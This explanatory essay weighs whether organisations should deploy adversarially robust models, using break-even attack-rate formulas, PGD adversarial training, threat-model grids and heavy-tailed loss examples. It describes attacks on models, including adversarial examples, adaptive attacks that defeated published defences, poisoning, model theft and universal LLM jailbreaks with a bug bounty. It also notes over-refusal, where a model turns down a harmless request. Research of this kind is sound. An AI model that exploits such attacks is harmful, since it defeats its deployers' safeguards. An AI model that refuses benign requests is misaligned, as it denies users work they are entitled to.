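# Accuracy and compute costs as an argument against deploying adversarially robust models

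## What adversarial robustness is and how a model is trained for it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs even when someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that neural networks that classified photographs well would misclassify them after changes too small for a person to notice. Much of the work since then has been on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "lorry" to a picture, but malware detectors, fraud filters and language models have the same kind of weakness.

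Adversarial training has the best record of producing robust models, but the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and takes more computation to train. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) concluded that most companies should not build robust models because attacks are too unlikely to justify these drawbacks. Others answer that a rare attack can do enormous harm, that attackers will become more common, or that robust training improves a model in ways unrelated to attacks. Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so it helps to define them exactly first.

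### An image with one wrong label

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and raised or lowered its pixel values by about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet labelled the first "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the second "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the picture.

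To explain why such small changes can be enough, Goodfellow and colleagues started with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are *n* inputs, the weights have an average size of *m*, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the most damaging direction. The total then shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each one moves by only ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Neural networks are more complicated, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

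Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size, because its effects mostly cancel out. For the same reason, training on random noise prepares a model poorly for an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with random noise added, it still misread 86.2% of adversarial examples, while a network trained on adversarial examples misread 17.9%. Random testing is also likely to miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker searches for such failures deliberately, which is why researchers study *worst-case robustness*, meaning correct behaviour under the strongest attack that the rules allow.

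### The rules of the attack, and how to score a model under them

Those rules are the *threat model*, the stated limits on what an attacker knows and may change. It usually also includes the attacker's goal. For example, the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Researchers tend to assume that the attacker has full access to the network and its weights, because a defence that depends on secrecy is of little use once its design leaks.

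The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. For images, the usual budget applies to each pixel value separately, and a common choice is 8/255. A digital colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the values at once, raising some and lowering others. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8 or ε = 0.031, depending on the scale they use for pixel values.

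A per-pixel limit covers only a narrow part of what attackers do. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, can change as much code as they like provided that the program still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but defend it as a minimum because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones, however. An organisation that trains a model for robustness at 8/255 therefore gets protection against a precisely defined attack, which may not be the attack it has reason to fear.

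*Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each input within the threat model. A *standard model*, meaning one trained without any defence against adversarial examples, can have high clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories that is the field's usual test bed, the *RobustBench* leaderboard, kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a standard model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255.

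Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because nobody can try every permitted change to an image. Any reported figure therefore depends on the attack used to test the model, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. For this reason, researchers ask for *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) adds that the attacker should build the attack after the defence is complete, restricted only by the threat model.

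Earlier defences show why the demand is so strict. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then made the network's output jump erratically, so attacks that rely on smooth slopes could no longer find the adversarial examples, which still existed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around this defence and twelve others, all from leading conferences. The inventors of nearly all thirteen had run their own adaptive evaluations. In most cases the defended model ended up no more accurate under attack than an undefended one, so an organisation that deployed it would pay for the defence and get no benefit.

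Adversarial training has held up much better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and that robustness under one threat model does not carry over to another. The main alternative is a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can affect the output. According to the same paper, that size is typically smaller than even a change people cannot see.

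### Adversarial training, one step at a time

*Adversarial training* means training on attacked versions of the data, which the training program produces afresh as the model learns. The form that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

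Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the attacker's change. The condition under "max" keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. *L* is the loss, which is large when the network's answer is badly wrong. Inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change that maximizes the loss. Outside them, training adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Standard training minimizes the average loss on the unaltered images instead.

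If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change to the image can fool the network. No practical method finds the exact worst change, but *projected gradient descent* (PGD) finds an approximate one in a series of small steps. A gradient measures how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each of a set of numbers. PGD computes the gradient for the pixels and uses it to raise the loss, whereas standard training computes it for the weights to lower the loss.

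1. Take an image from the training data and shift its pixel values by random amounts within the budget.
2. Run the network on the shifted image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Move each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third operations for a set number of steps, *T*.
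5. Compute the loss on the final image, with the original correct label, and update the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, steps two and three together are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right)$$

where Π stands for the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Take the red value of 120 again, and suppose that the random start puts it at 117 and that the loss always rises with more red. The value climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, beyond the limit, so the projection returns it to 128, and the seventh step leaves it there. The same thing happens to the other 3,071 numbers in the image, each with its own direction.

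To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other attacks of the same kind will not do much better.

Robust training needs more compute partly because PGD takes several steps. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so seven steps add seven such passes before the one that updates the weights. A single large step would take much less compute, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trained their digit classifier that way. But when Mądry and colleagues tried it with larger budgets, the networks adapted to that one predictable attack and had no resistance to PGD. They also found that robust training needs bigger networks. Small networks that could learn digits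 well by standard training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

The second drawback, lower accuracy on ordinary images, comes from the last step, in which the weights adjust to altered images instead of the originals. A standard model uses any pattern that correlates with the correct label, however weakly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that an attacker can reverse the weak patterns without exceeding the budget, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them. The network then can't use them on ordinary images either.

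The "wide" CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so errors on ordinary images rose from about 5 in 100 to about 13. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attacker. When the attacker had full access to the network, it classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack and 50.0% under a seven-step attack. When the attacker had prepared the adversarial examples on a separate standard network, it classified about 86% correctly. The leading models on RobustBench now have clean accuracies above 93% and higher robust accuracies than this network.

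### The choice that an organisation faces

An organisation that has decided to use a model for some task, such as screening loan applications, can deploy a standard model or a robust one. This choice is separate from whether to use machine learning at all and from which other safeguards to adopt, such as human review of large loans, which could accompany either model. In a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Apostol Vassilev treated accuracy and adversarial robustness as properties that no system can maximise together, and left organisations to set priorities for each system and use.

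The *accuracy gap*, *z*, is the clean accuracy of the standard model minus that of the robust model. For the wide network above, it was 7.9 percentage points. The *attack rate*, ρ, is the share of all inputs to the deployed model that are adversarial. The *harm ratio*, *k*, is the harm from an error caused by an attacker divided by the harm from an ordinary error. It could be large for loans because, as Raff and colleagues observe, an honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The robust model does less total harm than the standard one when ρ is above the *break-even attack rate*, which depends on *z*, *k* and how well each model does under attack. The extra cost of training the robust model raises this break-even rate.

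The organisation pays for the extra computation only when it trains or retrains the model, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs lasts for as long as the model is in use, whether or not anyone attacks it.

For language models, the adversarial input is typically a prompt worded to draw out an answer the model should refuse, and no pixel budget limits the wording. The counterpart of lost clean accuracy is *over-refusal*, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program might get a warning about violence. Defending the model also takes extra computation, which may go into further training on attack prompts or into filters that check each request and reply. Such filters run every time a person uses the system, so they add computation after training too.

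## The case that robustness costs more than it saves

People in computer security have long objected to some precautions because they burden everyone, while only a few people would ever have become victims. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) applied this objection to the advice given to internet users about passwords, web addresses and browser warnings. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering, the average loss per user is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing, in which criminals imitate a real website to steal passwords.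 He concluded that users who ignore such advice act rationally.

Raff and colleagues make the same kind of argument about robust models. Consider a model that handles a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If the robust version is 5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs, it makes about 50,000 extra mistakes on them a day. Even if it stopped every attack, it would make 50 extra mistakes for each attack stopped. Using it would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than 50 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

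Besides the loss of accuracy, they point to the extra money and expertise that robust training takes. They cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to it. They also argue that attacks are rare, partly because attackers usually have easier ways to get what they want. Where attacks do occur, a company can often prevent them more cheaply by changing the system around the model, for instance by limiting who may use it.

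Carlini, Mądry, Goodfellow and colleagues, who themselves build and test robust models, wrote that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and an error on an adversarial input would do little harm. They added that the difference in harm between errors on clean and adversarial inputs depends on what the system is for.

### The break-even attack rate

These considerations fit into one inequality. Its unit of harm is the ordinary error, so a mistake on an unattacked input counts as 1 and a mistake on an attacked input counts as *k*, the harm ratio. Let *A* be the clean accuracy of the standard model and *A* − *z* that of the robust model. Let *s* and *r* be the shares of attacked inputs that the standard and robust models get right. Let *d* be the extra training cost per prediction, measured in ordinary errors. It equals the extra cost of robust training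 divided by the number of predictions the model will make before its next retraining, and then by the cost of one ordinary error.

Attacked inputs make up a share ρ of the total and ordinary inputs make up the rest, so the average harm per input from each model is

$$H_{\text{standard}}=(1-\rho)(1-A)+\rho k(1-s)$$

$$H_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)(1-A+z)+\rho k(1-r)+d$$

The robust model is the better choice when its total is lower. After cancelling the terms that appear in both lines, this condition becomes

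$$\rho k(r-s) > (1-\rho)z+d$$

The left side is the harm that the robust model prevents on attacked inputs. The right side is the harm that it adds on ordinary inputs, plus the extra training cost. Solving for ρ gives the break-even attack rate:

$$\rho^{*}=\frac{z+d}{z+k(r-s)}$$

This rate rises with the accuracy gap and the training cost, and falls with the harm ratio and the gain in accuracy on attacked inputs.

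Raff and colleagues worked with a simpler version. They assumed that every attack on the standard model succeeds, so *s* = 0. They also assumed, in effect, that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones, so *r* = *A* − *z*. If the two kinds of error do equal harm and training costs nothing extra, the break-even condition is

$$\rho(A-z)=(1-\rho)z$$

The ρ*z* terms cancel, leaving *z* = ρ*A*. An organisation therefore breaks even when the accuracy it loses equals the attack rate times the accuracy of its standard model.

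In their example, the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. To match it overall, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 100,000 inputs, the standard model fails on all 1,000 attacks and on 5% of the other 99,000, which makes 5,950 errors. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate on both attacks and other inputs also makes 5,950 errors.

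Training costs make the condition stricter. If *D* is the extra training cost per prediction in money, the robust model pays for itself only when an ordinary error costs more than

$$\frac{D}{\rho A-z}$$

Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the robust model in the example is 94.5% accurate, half a percentage point below the standard one. The denominator is then 0.0095 − 0.005, or 0.0045. If the model makes 100 million predictions, the extra training costs one cent per prediction, and the robust model is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $2.20. If it makes only a million predictions, an error has to cost more than about $220. The training cost is therefore a much greater obstacle for an organisation that rarely uses its model. If *z* is larger than ρ*A*, the robust model isn't worthwhile at any error cost, because it makes more errors in total.

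Two of Raff and colleagues' equations contain slips, although their results for equal costs are correct. Their general break-even equation, which allows the two kinds of error to have different costs, lacks a factor of *z* in one term. Their equation with training costs subtracts the harm from successful attacks on the robust model, when it should add it.

One of their conclusions is also mistaken. They write that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate, and infer that it will be ineffective there because robust training would make an already poor model worse. But by their own formula, the benefit per prediction is ρ*A* − *z*, which grows with *A*, because an attacker can only spoil answers that the model would otherwise have got right. The rest of the argument does not depend on this point.

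### How many attacks would justify the robust models that exist

Both assumptions about attacked inputs favour the robust model, which makes 94.05% a lenient threshold. Real robust models do much worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. If the robust model instead gets 70% of attacked inputs right and the standard model still gets none, the robust model prevents 700 errors in 1,000 attacks. The two models then break even when the robust model makes 700 more errors than the standard model on the 99,000 ordinary inputs. This is a loss of 0.71 percentage points, so the required clean accuracy rises to about 94.3%.

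The assumption that every attack on a standard model succeeds is just as favourable to the robust model. It is reasonable for an attacker who has a copy of the model, but Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image classifier succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the standard model in the example makes 330 errors on the 1,000 attacked inputs instead of 1,000, and 5,280 errors in all. A robust model would then need 94.72% accuracy on both kinds of input to match it, so it could lose less than a third of a percentage point. An attacker who fails can try again, but the formula already counts each new attempt in the attack rate.

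Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, applied the same reasoning to published models as part of a game-theoretic study of attackers and defenders. They defined a model's *correct classification rate* as its accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs:

$$\text{CCR}(\rho)=(1-\rho)\times\text{clean accuracy}+\rho\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

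On a graph with the attack rate along the bottom, each model is a straight line that runs from its clean accuracy at the left, where nobody attacks, to its robust accuracy at the right, where every input is an attack. The standard model's line starts higher but falls more steeply. The two lines cross at

$$\rho^{*}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where Δ<sub>acc</sub> is the accuracy gap and Δ<sub>rob</sub> is the robust model's advantage on attacked inputs. This is the general formula above with *k* = 1 and no extra training cost. To the left of the crossing, Samsinger and colleagues advise organisations to keep the standard model.

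The wide, robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues makes fewer errors overall than a standard network only if attacks exceed a certain share of inputs, which Samsinger and colleagues put at about 17%. The published accuracies give a slightly lower threshold, roughly one input in six or seven. The robust network is 7.9 points less accurate on clean images and gets 45.8% of attacked images right, so the threshold is 14.7% if the standard network gets every attacked image wrong and about 16% if it gets 4% of them right.

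Samsinger and colleagues also compared a standard model with several versions of a robust model that Shafahi and colleagues trained in 2019 by a quicker method. The standard model was the best choice when attacks made up less than about 10% of inputs. A lightly protected version, which lost less clean accuracy, was best between about 10% and 30%, and a more strongly protected version was best above that. The other versions were not the best choice at any attack rate. An organisation that expects a moderate number of attacks may therefore do better with a mildly robust model than with the most robust one available. But Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the share of inputs an attacker can influence may realistically be as low as 1%, and at that rate the standard model is the best choice in all these comparisons.

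Robust models have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model. If the standard model fails under every attack, the break-even attack rate is about 7.3%, which is roughly half the rate for Mądry and colleagues' network but still far above 1%.

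Bunzel compares the accuracy gap to an insurance premium, suggesting that a 2-point gap might be acceptable in exchange for protection, while a 10-point gap might make the model unusable. If robust accuracy is 75%, a model with a 2-point gap breaks even at an attack rate of about 2.6%, and one with a 10-point gap at about 11.8%. To break even at an attack rate of 1%, the gap could be no larger than about three quarters of a point. These figures assume a harm ratio of 1, and the break-even attack rates fall roughly in proportion as the ratio rises.

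They also assume that real attackers use the attack that the benchmark measures. The robust accuracy of 75.28% is for the usual budget of 8/255. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. If only half of the attacks on a real system fit the benchmark's threat model, and the robust model has no advantage against the rest, its average advantage on attacked inputs halves and the break-even rate for Bunzel's example rises from 7.3% to 13.6%.

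### Why attackers may leave the model alone

The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on the attack rate, which Raff and colleagues expect to be low for most companies. Their main reason is that someone able to attack a model can usually reach the same goal more easily in another way. To make a hospital's model misread a cancer scan, for example, an attacker would have to get into the hospital's systems and alter the image unnoticed. An attacker with that access could more easily alter the patient's medical record. Similarly, malware writers do not need to compute adversarial changes, because widely available "packing" tools already get their programs past antivirus software by disguising the contents.

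Sometimes nobody has much to gain from an attack. Researchers often describe an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a road sign, but Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about models that a company uses only internally. Few outsiders have the opportunity or a reason to fool a model that takes no input from customers.

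To organise these judgements, Raff and colleagues drew up a grid of three kinds of attack and three levels of attacker knowledge. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns. In an *inversion* attack, the attacker extracts information about the training data or copies the model. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker uses adversarial examples against a finished model. A *black-box* attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs, a *grey-box* attacker knows some details of the model, and a *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model and has its training data.

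| Kind of attack | Black-box attacker | Grey-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent. "Impractical" ones require so much information that they cost the attacker too much. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but a company can handle them with readily available measures other than a robust model. "Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and Raff and colleagues write that a robust model would be an important defence against them.

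They rate poisoning as unrealistic because tests have often found it ineffective, and because a company can check who labels its data or go back to an older copy. It can also cryptographically sign each image and its label, which makes any later change to either obvious. They recommend countering inversion with *differential privacy*, which adds randomness to make it hard to learn anything about one person's data. They expect few thieves to copy models, since a copy can be no better than the original and building a rival model may take less effort.

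White-box attacks get the lowest rating in every row. An outsider normally has to break into the company's computers to learn everything about a model, and a breach like that causes more urgent problems than an attack on the model. A robust model would be a second line of defence at best. The low rating is a problem for adversarial training, because researchers usually train and test robust models against a white-box attacker. If Raff and colleagues are right, most companies that deploy such models accept lower clean accuracy to defend against an attacker they will never face.

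Grey-box evasion is more plausible. Many companies build their image classifiers on networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so an attacker can guess much of the design. A black-box attacker knows less about the model, but can send it repeated inputs and use each output to improve the attack slightly.

The grid supports the recommendation less strongly than it may first seem to. Adversarial training defends against evasion, so a company choosing between a standard and a robust model needs to look mainly at the bottom row. Raff and colleagues rate two of the three cases in that row as realistic, and those two cover almost any model that takes inputs from the public. The deciding factor against robustness is their estimate of how often such attacks happen, which is "low" for black-box attackers and "medium" for grey-box ones. They give no numbers for these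 ratings, which they say come from the scenario and their own judgement. In the 2025 version of the paper, they add that the ratings describe an average company, not any particular one.

If "medium" meant an attack rate of 1%, the standard model would be the better choice in all the comparisons above with equal harm, but at 10% the robust model would be better in Bunzel's example. An organisation therefore needs to estimate its own attack rate, which the grid does not provide, before it can use the argument.

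### Protection outside the model

Besides using a robust model, deployers can limit the damage from attacks by changing the system around the model. Raff and colleagues recommend several such changes, each of which lowers the attack rate or makes it easier to estimate.

A company can restrict who uses the model. If users have to register a credit card or obtain a secret key, an attacker has to take a risk or spend effort before sending the first input. The company can also add fixed rules written by people. A bank might hold any large transfer to a new account for a day, whatever its fraud model predicts. An attacker would then have to get around the rule as well as the model.

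Frequent retraining is another defence. Building an attack takes time, and the attack may no longer work if the company has replaced the model by then. Retraining every three months is a slow version of this. Frequent retraining suits standard models better than robust ones, because the company pays for training each time, and Raff and colleagues believe that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Retraining may not stop every attack, however. Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversarial example that fools one model will often fool another, even one with a different design and different training data.

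Raff and colleagues advise every company to audit its model by having people carefully label a random sample of the inputs. Assuming all attacks on a standard model succeed, every attack causes an error, so the attack rate can't be much higher than the error rate in the sample. This would be very informative for a model that is almost always right. But for the 95%-accurate model in their example, the audit would find errors in about 6% of cases, which would only show that the attack rate is at most about 6%. To tell whether the attack rate was above or below 1%, the auditors would have to distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary ones, and the most carefully made adversarial examples look like ordinary images.

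Information about users may help a company spot attacks. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service with a customer who appears to live in France but sends requests in many language pairs, none of which includes French. This customer may be trying to copy the model, and the company could investigate the account without changing the model.

Such measures can change which model is the better choice. Suppose attacks make up 10% of inputs and a robust model breaks even at 7.3%, as in Bunzel's example. The robust model is then the better choice. If a registration requirement keeps out half of the attacks, the attack rate falls to about 5% and the standard model becomes the better one. The company could still add a robust model, but its benefit against the remaining attacks would have to justify its cost.

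Raff and colleagues concede that outside measures can inconvenience users and make more work for staff. Herley's objection applies to these measures too, because a registration requirement burdens every honest customer to stop a few dishonest ones, and some honest customers may go elsewhere. A fair comparison would convert this burden into an equivalent number of ordinary errors, the unit used for the accuracy gap. Raff and colleagues do not do this, and their claim that outside measures are cheaper is a professional judgement about typical cases. The claim is most plausible for measures a company would want anyway, such as audits and access keys.

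### Who should build robust models anyway

Raff and colleagues address their advice to most companies, but they name several kinds of organisation for which robustness should be a priority. Governments face hostile states that have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Banks and other financial institutions are under constant attack because the possible rewards are so high. The third group is commercially successful companies that supply models for other firms to use in their own products. An attacker who compromised such a model could quietly influence or attack the customers further down the chain. Hospitals are not on the list, even though some may use machine learning to detect payment fraud, because criminals currently find it easier to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom.

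Raff and colleagues also used eight reported cases to identify two situations in which robust models seem most useful. In one, thieves have already stolen a company's data and can use it to prepare a white-box attack. In the other, the company has to give users the model itself, so it can't solve the problem by restricting access. An antivirus program, for example, runs on home computers, so anyone can buy a copy, take it apart and search for changes that get a malicious file past it.

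Organisations in the high-risk groups do not need to make all of their models robust. Raff and colleagues recommend that they list the models they use and the plausible attacks on each, then reserve robust training for the models at highest risk. They say a defence designed for one specific problem can be both stronger and cheaper than a general-purpose one. They also want companies outside the high-risk groups to include robustness in their long-term plans, because attackers will eventually target a company's model if it improves everything else.

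These exceptions include many of the systems that people have good reason to attack, such as fraud filters at banks and malware detectors on home computers. The advice to keep the standard model may therefore be right for most companies but not apply to the systems that face a large share of attacks.

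## The reply from rare but severe attacks

The break-even attack rates of 7% to 17% in the comparisons above assume that an error caused by an attacker does no more harm than any other error. Defenders of robust models answer that the attacker chooses which error happens. Suppose a malware detector misses one malicious file in a hundred, and most malicious files are minor nuisances. Most of its ordinary misses will then be minor too, but an attacker may evade the detector to get ransomware into a hospital. An average over all predictions gives both kinds of miss the same weight.

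In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue that models in high-stakes settings must withstand both attackers and very rare accidents, because rare events can do so much damage. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. No attacker was needed, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that preparing a model for worst-case attacks may also prepare it for extreme events that arise by chance. Carlini and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that if a powerful attacker can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by accident.

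This extra benefit covers only accidents that resemble the attacks in the threat model. Hendrycks and colleagues mention stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or held upside down by a traffic officer, and none of these is a change of 8/255 to each pixel value. They ask researchers to study a wider range of attacks, which is different from advising organisations to deploy existing robust models.

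Developers of language models justify their safeguards against biological weapons by the severity of the possible harm. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional filters, although it had not determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety wanted "near perfection", with people ready to catch harmful uses that the automatic systems miss.

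The developers took a similar position in 2026, but their estimates of the danger differ from model to model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* calls for developing safeguards alongside the models' abilities and for giving advanced models to people who work on defences against disease. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain how much the model might speed up experts' work.

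### How severity changes the break-even rate

The break-even attack rate is roughly inversely proportional to the harm ratio *k*. The table shows how far the rate falls as *k* rises, starting from the 17% that Samsinger and colleagues gave for Mądry and colleagues' network.

| Harm ratio *k* | Break-even attack rate | Attacks per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 170,000 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 20,000 |
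| 100 | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.020% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020% | 20 |

At an attack rate of 1%, which Samsinger and colleagues thought might be realistic, this network is worth using if a successful attack does more than about 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For the more accurate model in Bunzel's example, the threshold is about 8 times.

A bank usually recovers much less from a fraudster than from an honest borrower whose loan it approved by mistake. Raff and colleagues write that the two kinds of error may differ in cost by orders of magnitude, which could make a robust model worthwhile. Suppose a bank loses all of a $20,000 loan to a fraudster, but an average of $200 on each honest borrower it approves by mistake. The harm ratio is then 100, and the break-even attack rate is 0.2%. A ratio of 10,000 would require the fraudster to take $2 million with a single $20,000 application,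 which is impossible, though a fraudster could take that much through a hundred such applications. Very high ratios apply only where one wrong prediction can release something far more valuable than an ordinary loan.

### Attacks that work more than once

Raff and colleagues describe a government tax office in China that used facial recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals stole other people's photographs, used deepfakes (realistic synthetic videos) to make the faces respond as if they were live, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think fingerprint checks, or secret keys issued in person, would have been a better defence than a more robust model. The case is therefore good evidence that attacks can be severe, but weaker evidence for training robust models.

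Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that fools one copy will normally fool the others, and successful attacks can come in clusters. A model might face 1,000 attacks a year, of which 1% succeed on average. If each attack succeeds independently, about ten succeed in a typical year and more than 20 almost never do. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a method that works every time, and no attack succeeds otherwise, then all 1,000 attacks succeed in about one year in 100 and none succeed in the other years.

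The long-run average is ten successes a year in both cases, so the break-even formula gives the same result for both. The difference matters greatly to an organisation that could survive 20 successful attacks in a year but not 1,000. The second case is also harder to recognise, because there is a 90% chance of going ten years without a successful attack.

For language models, the main worry about reuse is *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of wording prompts that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal one works reliably across many requests. Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. It reasons that making a weapon is a long process that often fails, so someone who wanted a model's help would need many answers over a long period, and a trick that works on one question would be of little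 use to them.

A developer can limit reuse of an attack by fixing the weakness quickly. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, one researcher found one and collected the full reward, and the company then fixed the problem. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

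### Why past losses may be a poor guide

The break-even formula uses a single average for the harm from an attack. This average can be very hard to estimate if losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) contrasts these with light-tailed losses, whose probability falls exponentially with size.

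In a simple example, incidents cost between $10,000 and $1 billion. One in five costs at least $100,000, one in five of those costs at least $1 million, and so on up to the maximum.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| $100,000 | 16% | $16,000 |
| $1 million | 3.2% | $32,000 |
| $10 million | 0.64% | $64,000 |
| $100 million | 0.128% | $128,000 |
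| $1 billion | 0.032% | $320,000 |

The average loss is $568,000, and more than half of it comes from the billion-dollar incidents, which happen about once in 3,000. If an organisation has had 50 incidents, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them cost it more than $1 million. The average loss in its records would then typically be about $56,000, a tenth of the true figure. If it used those records to estimate the harm ratio, it would calculate a break-even attack rate about ten times too high and might wrongly reject a robust model.

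Without the $1 billion limit, each new row of the table would add twice as much to the average as the row before it, so the average would be infinite. Statisticians describe such distributions by a *tail index* α, where the probability that a loss exceeds a large amount *V* is proportional to 1/*V*<sup>α</sup>. The average is infinite if α is 1 or less, and in the example α is about 0.7.

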